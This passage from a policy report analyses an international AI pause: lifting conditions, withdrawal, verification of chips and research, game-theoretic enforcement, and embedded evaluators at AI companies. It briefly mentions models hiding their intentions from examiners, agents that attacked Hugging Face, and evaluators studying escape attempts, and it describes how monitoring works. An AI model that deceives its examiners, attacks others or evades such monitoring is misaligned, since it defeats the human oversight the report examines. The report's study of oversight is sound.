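The medium accuracy rating for the incident condition seems generous. Finke concedes that a lack of incidents under the limits would reveal little about the more powerful models that come after the limits. "No incidents" would also need a threshold, since one database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025.

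Only progress in preparedness rates high on accuracy. Preparedness includes technical safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or sudden job losses. Negotiators could require a mathematical proof that a system cannot produce harmful output, or an explanation of its outputs in concepts that people understand. They could also require that skilled testers fail to make it misbehave, but this test can mislead. In one case that Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system without anyone getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developers opened it to the public, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days.

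### Finke's five years and Scher's indefinite halt

Finke recommends choosing the condition later because nobody yet knows which one would be good enough. Governments took a similar approach to the ozone layer, committing mainly to research in the 1985 Vienna Convention and agreeing on binding cuts in Montreal two years later. AI moves too fast for binding limits to come second, so the compute limit would apply from the start and only the conditions for raising it would be decided later.

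A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, which the parties would then have to accept. If they did not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Requiring their consent is meant to prevent conditions that are too lax or too strict, though Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide if unanimity looked unlikely.

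A party could also leave at any time on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. This period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but one company finished a frontier facility in about four. A notice period no longer than that would let the parties leave in time to stay ahead.

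This reasoning depends on where the limit is. A thousand chips can reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month, so an outsider might not need a new data centre to match a limit that low. The clause is meant for a threat from outside, but the United States or China could use it against the other. Parties to earlier treaties have judged for themselves what counts as extraordinary. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it cited possible missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, and Russia could not overrule it. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

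The larger problem is that the pause ends by default if the parties don't agree. Bloc A could end it by rejecting every condition proposed in year five and then refusing the extension. New START's fixed term and single extension created the same weakness. This design may still be the most that wary governments would sign.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has the opposite default. It has no end date, and although a conference would review it every three years, amending it would require both the United States and China to agree. The restrictions are supposed to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. The details are open to debate, but the possible conditions include:

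- a research field with a record, over several years, of solving problems in AI alignment
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a single, internationally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously

They accept that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk, but they want an agreement that can last longer if five years are not enough. They reason that it is easier to shorten a long halt than to rely on extending a short one.

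Their draft allows withdrawal on 12 months' notice, but the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the other parties could respond with sabotage or even military strikes. Few governments would use such an exit, so in the example Bloc A would be almost as bound as under simple continuation. But a great power determined to leave might keep its chips. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions.

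The parties could combine the two proposals by keeping Finke's five-year deadline for writing the conditions but leaving the limits in force if they missed it. They would also have a right to leave, through a process that was slow but not ruinous.

### Could a pause become permanent?

Some critics fear that a temporary pause would never end. If companies had to prove that a new model was safe, they might never manage it, because a model could hide its intentions even from people examining it closely. The pause might also become harder to lift, because governments would grow more nervous as unused chips and ideas accumulated. People worried about their jobs rather than superintelligence might also campaign to keep the limits.

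Some moratoria have become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium that grew into a complete phase-out. But biologists who voluntarily halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 soon resumed them under safety rules.

Whaling is the critics' best evidence, because many governments came to oppose commercial whaling regardless of how many whales there were. The reasons for an AI pause could shift in the same way. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because AI might escape human control, but they say world leaders may also want to require solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting it. Those problems could take longer to solve than any technical one.

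The geoengineering cancellations suggest that a pause need not become permanent, since Britain agreed to fund outdoor experiments 13 years after the SPICE team cancelled its own. Resuming took no international vote, and worry about the climate had grown. The Antarctic ban is weaker evidence on whether a pause would end, because its supporters never promised that mining would begin.

A permanent AI pause would also have far greater drawbacks than the whaling moratorium has had. People would die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure, and as training became cheaper, governments would have to monitor more and more computers to enforce the limits. These drawbacks give critics a good reason to object, but also make a pause less likely to last forever. The whaling moratorium survived partly because few people wanted the meat and the countries that did could exempt themselves. Companies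 and armed forces would push much harder to resume AI development.

*Mitigating pause failures*, from the pro-pause campaign group PauseAI, responds to critics' fear of a permanent pause by specifying in advance that development should resume when it becomes possible to build provably safe AI. This condition is clear, but Finke notes that many AI developers treat provable safety as intractable. If they are right, the condition would never be met and the pause would be permanent.

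### Would companies prepare for a sprint?

A known end date creates the opposite danger. If companies are confident that governments won't renew a pause, they can spend its last years buying chips, collecting data and designing the models they will train as soon as it ends. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the pause debate, describes such a rush. Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan describes, has a pause from 2035 to 2040, which would give companies five years to prepare.

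Governments could restrict the preparations too, but Finke warns that this would make the agreement harder to enforce. The end date would also give lobbyists a deadline to organise around.

The older cases offer little evidence on whether a fixed end date encourages countries to prepare to resume, because none of them had a true expiry date. Japan kept its Antarctic fleet working under special permits after its commercial whaling stopped, so it had ships and crews ready, but it did this without an end date to prepare for. Russia's Antarctic surveys could be preparation for 2048, though Russia was surveying before the mining ban took effect.

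New START is a better test, since both governments had known for five years when it would end. The United States had kept nuclear capacity in reserve, and a State Department official said the president could now order it into use. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on the treaty, warned that Russia could "sprint ahead" in loading extra warheads onto its missiles if the United States began to expand its own forces. Yet six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia was still keeping to the old limits and would do so as long as the United States did, according to Liang. The Council on Foreign Relations says both countries seem ready to deploy more weapons.

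This suggests that rivals don't always race ahead as soon as they can. But the temptation would probably be much stronger in AI, because a company could start selling a better model within weeks, while a government earns nothing by loading a stored warhead onto a missile.

Raising the limit gradually would make preparation less useful, because a company that had stockpiled chips could not use them all at once. If the limit tripled every six months, it would take seven increases, spread over three years, to get from 10²⁴ operations to more than 10²⁷. But gradual increases are possible only while the agreement is in force, and an expiry date removes the whole limit in a day.

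### Who decides that AI is safe enough?

Finke considers letting a council of AI safety experts decide whether to lift the limits, and describes two kinds of question it could answer. A broad question would be how likely human extinction is over the next 25 years if the limits are lifted, compared with keeping them. The answer would depend on how the council weighed very different risks, and governments that weighed them differently might feel they had surrendered too much control. A narrow question would be whether researchers have solved a list of specific problems, like the prize problems in mathematics. This would leave less room for opinion, but the list might omit whatever turned out to be dangerous.

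Companies that wanted to resume could influence the outcome, because they employ many of the people qualified to serve on the council and could train models to pass the particular tests it chose. Opponents of resuming could keep adding requirements or delay the decision. Finke suggests they could even cause AI incidents on purpose if lifting the limits required a period without incidents. If the limits could be lifted only after a particular country joined a global AI project, that country could keep them in place by staying out.

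In the whaling commission, politics mattered most among the governments, not the scientists. The Scientific Committee gave unanimous advice on safe catches, but governments never reopened the hunt because they could not agree on the inspection scheme. An expert council for AI could likewise do honest work that had no effect.

If the experts made the final decision, the blocs would compete for votes on the council. Suppose it has twelve members, five chosen by each bloc and two by other countries. If raising the limit takes seven votes, either bloc can win by persuading the two outsiders, who would face the kind of pressure that Japan denied putting on small island states. If it takes nine, a bloc also needs at least two of its rival's experts. Any four members can then block a decision, so each bloc has a veto, and the default applies whenever the blocs disagree.

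Some safeguards would make capture harder. The council could choose its tests before anyone knew which models would take them, pay independent testers to look for failures, and publish dissenting opinions. The parties could also require as many votes to add a condition as to remove one, so that neither side could easily change the terms later. A deadline for each verdict would prevent the kind of delay that ended the SPICE balloon test.

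The treaty would still have to say what happens if the council misses its deadline. The limit should probably stay where it is, because raising it too late is easier to correct than raising it too early. Governments that raise it a year late lose a year's benefits, but once developers have trained and released a dangerous model, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

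## How could an AI pause be monitored and enforced?

A limit achieves little if governments secretly ignore it, as the Soviet Union did when it misreported its whale catches. To check an AI pause, governments would need to inspect one another's chips, data centres, large training runs and research. Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once. Research is much harder to check, because a small team can do a lot of it with few chips.

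### Counting chips and finding data centres

Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking AI chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for hidden data centres later. Few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the main processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, though China is building its own supply chain.

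Inspectors would count the chips that each country declares and install cameras to check that none are removed. Later, servers around the world could locate the chips by sending them signals, since the delay before a reply limits how far away a chip can be. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so the method works only if nobody can extract the key.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on inspectors at first. Within 120 days, each country would have to register its large chip clusters and move them into monitored facilities. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Intelligence agencies can probably find an undeclared data centre with 10,000 chips or more, but smaller ones are harder to find.

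### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish that nobody is using them for a banned training run. One approach is compute accounting, in which the data centre logs what its chips do and inspectors verify enough of the log that the unverified chip time is too little for a banned run.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations, which would take H100 chips about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors must verify just over 90% of them. If it has 100,000 chips, they must verify just over 99%. Unverified hours also add up from month to month, so the standard would have to be stricter.

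Inspectors could verify a log by rerunning samples of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need the developer's code and data to do this, so the two countries would first have to build a data centre that both trusted not to leak them.

It may be simpler to make large training runs impractical. Chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to answer users' questions with it. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but limit the data entering and leaving each group to the small amount needed for text. Scher and Thiergart also favour attaching tamper-resistant processors to the chips. These could check a chip's memory against the declared work without revealing either to a foreign inspector.

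### Checking research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that would help governments check compliance with a ban on research into more capable AI. Limits on compute are less useful for this because early experiments are small. Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind two well-known models took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Testing an idea at full scale takes much more, so inspectors are more likely to notice it.

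Whistleblowers may be the best source of evidence. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, and a secret project would have to recruit some of them. Governments could reward people who report violations and offer them and their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

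At known AI companies, software could scan all research code and alert inspectors only to possible violations. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in training runs on monitored chips, because a new method would suggest that someone had done banned research elsewhere.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and progress in AI is making it worse. A secret project currently has to employ human experts, who might reveal it, but it will need only chips once AI systems can do the research themselves.

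| What to check | Method | When could it start? | What would rivals learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Now | Where the facilities are and how big they are |
| Chips and data centres | Chips report their positions | After two to five years of development | Rough locations |
| Training runs | Rerunning samples of declared work | Once both sides have a data centre they trust | Code and data, if that data centre leaks |
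| Training runs | Limiting data flow between groups of chips | Soon, with small changes to existing technology | Layout of the facility, but no code |
| Training runs | Tamper-resistant processors | After up to two years of design and testing, then fitting | Ideally only whether the rule was kept |
| Research | Whistleblowers and interviews | Now | Whatever the person reveals |
| Research | Automated code review | After adapting existing tools | Ideally only possible violations |

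Most of the monitoring methods that protect secrets are not ready. Scher and Thiergart think greater physical access can often make up for missing technology, so a pause that began soon would require governments to let foreign inspectors see more than a pause that began in five years. If inspectors still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch the chips off.

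### How much time is there to respond?

Discovering a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how that time shrinks during a pause.

*The leader and the follower.* One country is ahead in AI, and the other gains on it in two ways. The follower does its own research, and it also picks up the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a steady speed, the follower catches up after this many months:

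(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the gap, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research. Suppose the gap is 10 points, diffusion closes 10% of it a month and research adds half a point a month. The follower then catches up in 11 months. At its first-month pace of 1.5 points, it would take less than seven months, but its gains shrink as the gap closes, to 0.7 points a month when the gap is 2 points. In Gan's main example, where research also speeds up over time, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

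In a mutual pause, both countries stop making AI more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips. The capability gap between them stays the same. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that secretly starts advancing its AI late in the pause therefore closes the gap faster than one that cheats from the start. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

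*Credible responses.* Gan gives each outcome a value for the country concerned.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other country does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other advances | 0.6 |

A country that catches its rival cheating would rather race (a payoff of 1.0) than stay paused (0.6), so its threat to restart is believable.

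A country gains 0.7 compared with pausing if it cheats successfully, and loses 2.2 if it is caught in time. The usual rule is that cheating is deterred when the gain is no more than the chance of detection times the loss, so a 32% chance of detection is enough. As the response time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, which costs more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing.

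Cooperation is therefore possible only while, for each country,

(k/w) × ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] ≤ C − R

Gan's model depends on the values of successful cheating (B), a mutual pause (C) and a race (R), the response time in months (w), and the cost (k) of monitoring intense enough to produce one finding a month on average. Gan sets k at 27, so a pause is possible only if the response time is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. By month 24, enough monitoring would cost each country 1.8, and both would refuse to pay. Even before month 18.9, the model shows only that a pause is possible, since two countries that expect each other to race may still race.

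### What would change the 18.9 months?

| Change to the example | Cooperation is possible until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting development takes two months instead of no time | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| The follower agrees to match the leader's safety research, with verification | Month 25.5 |
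| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81% | Month 2.5 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month head start is decisive | Month 12.4 |

The pause in the example is due to last 36 months. The model stops at month 31.8 because a follower that cheated later could not catch up before the leader's planned restart.

Gan chose the values to illustrate the argument, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model also assumes that inspectors never make false accusations, and that being overtaken even briefly is a serious loss, even though the leader in the example would still be the first to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model probably makes cooperation look too easy, because its cost of monitoring leaves out any harm from showing secrets to a rival.

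Greater danger can also weaken the threat to restart. In Gan's scenario, a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather stay paused than race, even after catching the follower cheating. No amount of monitoring can then deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. Cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

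The finding that response time shrinks is more reliable than any of these dates, because it follows from letting compute grow while capabilities stand still. Slower compute growth would leave more time to respond, and the draft treaty would allow its American-Chinese council to cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

### The draft treaty's penalties

In Gan's model, the penalty for cheating is that the other country resumes the race. Scher and colleagues add several steps, most of which a government should try before using force:

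1. A government complains, and the accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. The council considers the evidence and may order an inspection, for which the country must open the site within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions.
4. Governments restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
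5. As a last resort, governments sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

A government that uses force must publicly state its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It doesn't need the council's permission, but the council reviews the action afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the action was justified and proportionate.

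These steps could work against a small country, because the United States and China would both want to stop it, but they are much weaker against either of those two. The council acts by consensus, so each could apparently block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had cheated. Each also has a veto in the UN Security Council.

The remaining options are measures that the United States and China could take against each other. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on weapons programmes in Iraq and Iran as precedents for using force, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, so a threat to do so is hard to believe.

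Trade sanctions are more plausible, though they work only while the target has something to lose, as the United States found when it threatened whaling countries. Taiwan and the Netherlands could help by withholding new chips and the machines that make them. They could not take back chips a country already had, and both would come under great pressure to resume sales.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

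Some monitoring inside AI companies has begun without a treaty. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic and called this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports such access with the case of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The problem arose early in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

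Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto its reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). But Anthropic can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

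The limits of this arrangement showed within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

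Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning. METR had faced fewer restrictions in an exercise that spring with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mentions no important cuts beyond those noted in the text.

OpenAI lets evaluators in for narrower tasks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to escape control, and may publicly describe the limits they worked under (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception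 (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Critics doubt that evaluators can restrain a company that has let them in voluntarily. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's voluntary scheme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators may not achieve much if they lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

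The critics are right about authority, but these evaluators are still useful. With daily access, they could notice if engineers used a new model for research before a promised waiting period ended. A law could make them harder to remove. Since 1978 the American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant, whether or not the owner wants them.

An international pause would need more than this, because China has little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company. The draft treaty would place American and Chinese auditors inside the organisations most likely to break the research ban. These auditors would see much of what Anthropic kept out of METR's report for fear of helping its competitors, and a government would fear that such access could help a rival state.

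### Benefits that only members share

A treaty can also reward countries for taking part. Under the draft treaty, only members could own large chip clusters or the equipment to make AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another under supervision, but not to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent computing power from monitored data centres, though Scher and colleagues say members could end that too.

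Access to advanced chips gives most countries a strong reason to join a pause, because they cannot make the chips themselves. Denying chips to countries outside the pause also takes less courage than punishing them, since a supplier only has to decline a sale. A similar rule already leaves whaling countries with few foreign buyers. But the United States and China already have many chips, so access to more would do little to keep them in the pause. They would need another benefit, such as shared safety research or a lower risk of disaster.

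Gan's numbers can be used to compare rewards with penalties. If both countries do the same amount of safety research, the value of a mutual pause rises from 2.5 to about 2.6, and the shortest workable response time falls from 6.9 months to 5.4. To get the same result from a penalty alone, a country caught cheating would have to lose a further 0.5, which is five times the increase in the pause's value.

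A reward for complying encourages compliance more than an equally large penalty for cheating, because a country that complies is certain to receive the reward, while one that cheats is penalized only if caught. A larger reward also makes both countries willing to spend more on monitoring. This comparison assumes that someone can impose the penalty, which is doubtful if the United States or China cheats. But a government that expects to win the AI race may not value the reward much.

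### When a major power leaves openly

A country that leaves a pause openly gives its rival more time to respond than one that cheats. In month 24 of Gan's example, the follower needs 5.7 months to reach the frontier, which the pause has frozen. The leader has all of that time to restart if the follower announces that it is leaving, but only about three weeks if the follower cheats and the leader finds out after five months.

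The draft treaty's 12-month notice period would give even more time, provided the departing country kept to the limits until it left. Nobody could easily force the United States or China to keep to them, or to give up its chips as the draft requires. The other power's obvious response would be to resume development, which would also end the pause.

Scher and colleagues mention ways to penalise withdrawal automatically. Each country could install switches in the other's data centres that permanently shut down the chips, or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Countries could also put important data centres in third countries, whose governments could seize them if the owner withdrew. The draft uses milder measures instead.

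An automatic penalty would be more credible than a threat of air strikes, but it could let a government shut down its rival's AI services, including those that hospitals and businesses relied on, during an unrelated crisis. Few governments would accept that risk unless they were already very afraid of what would happen without a pause.
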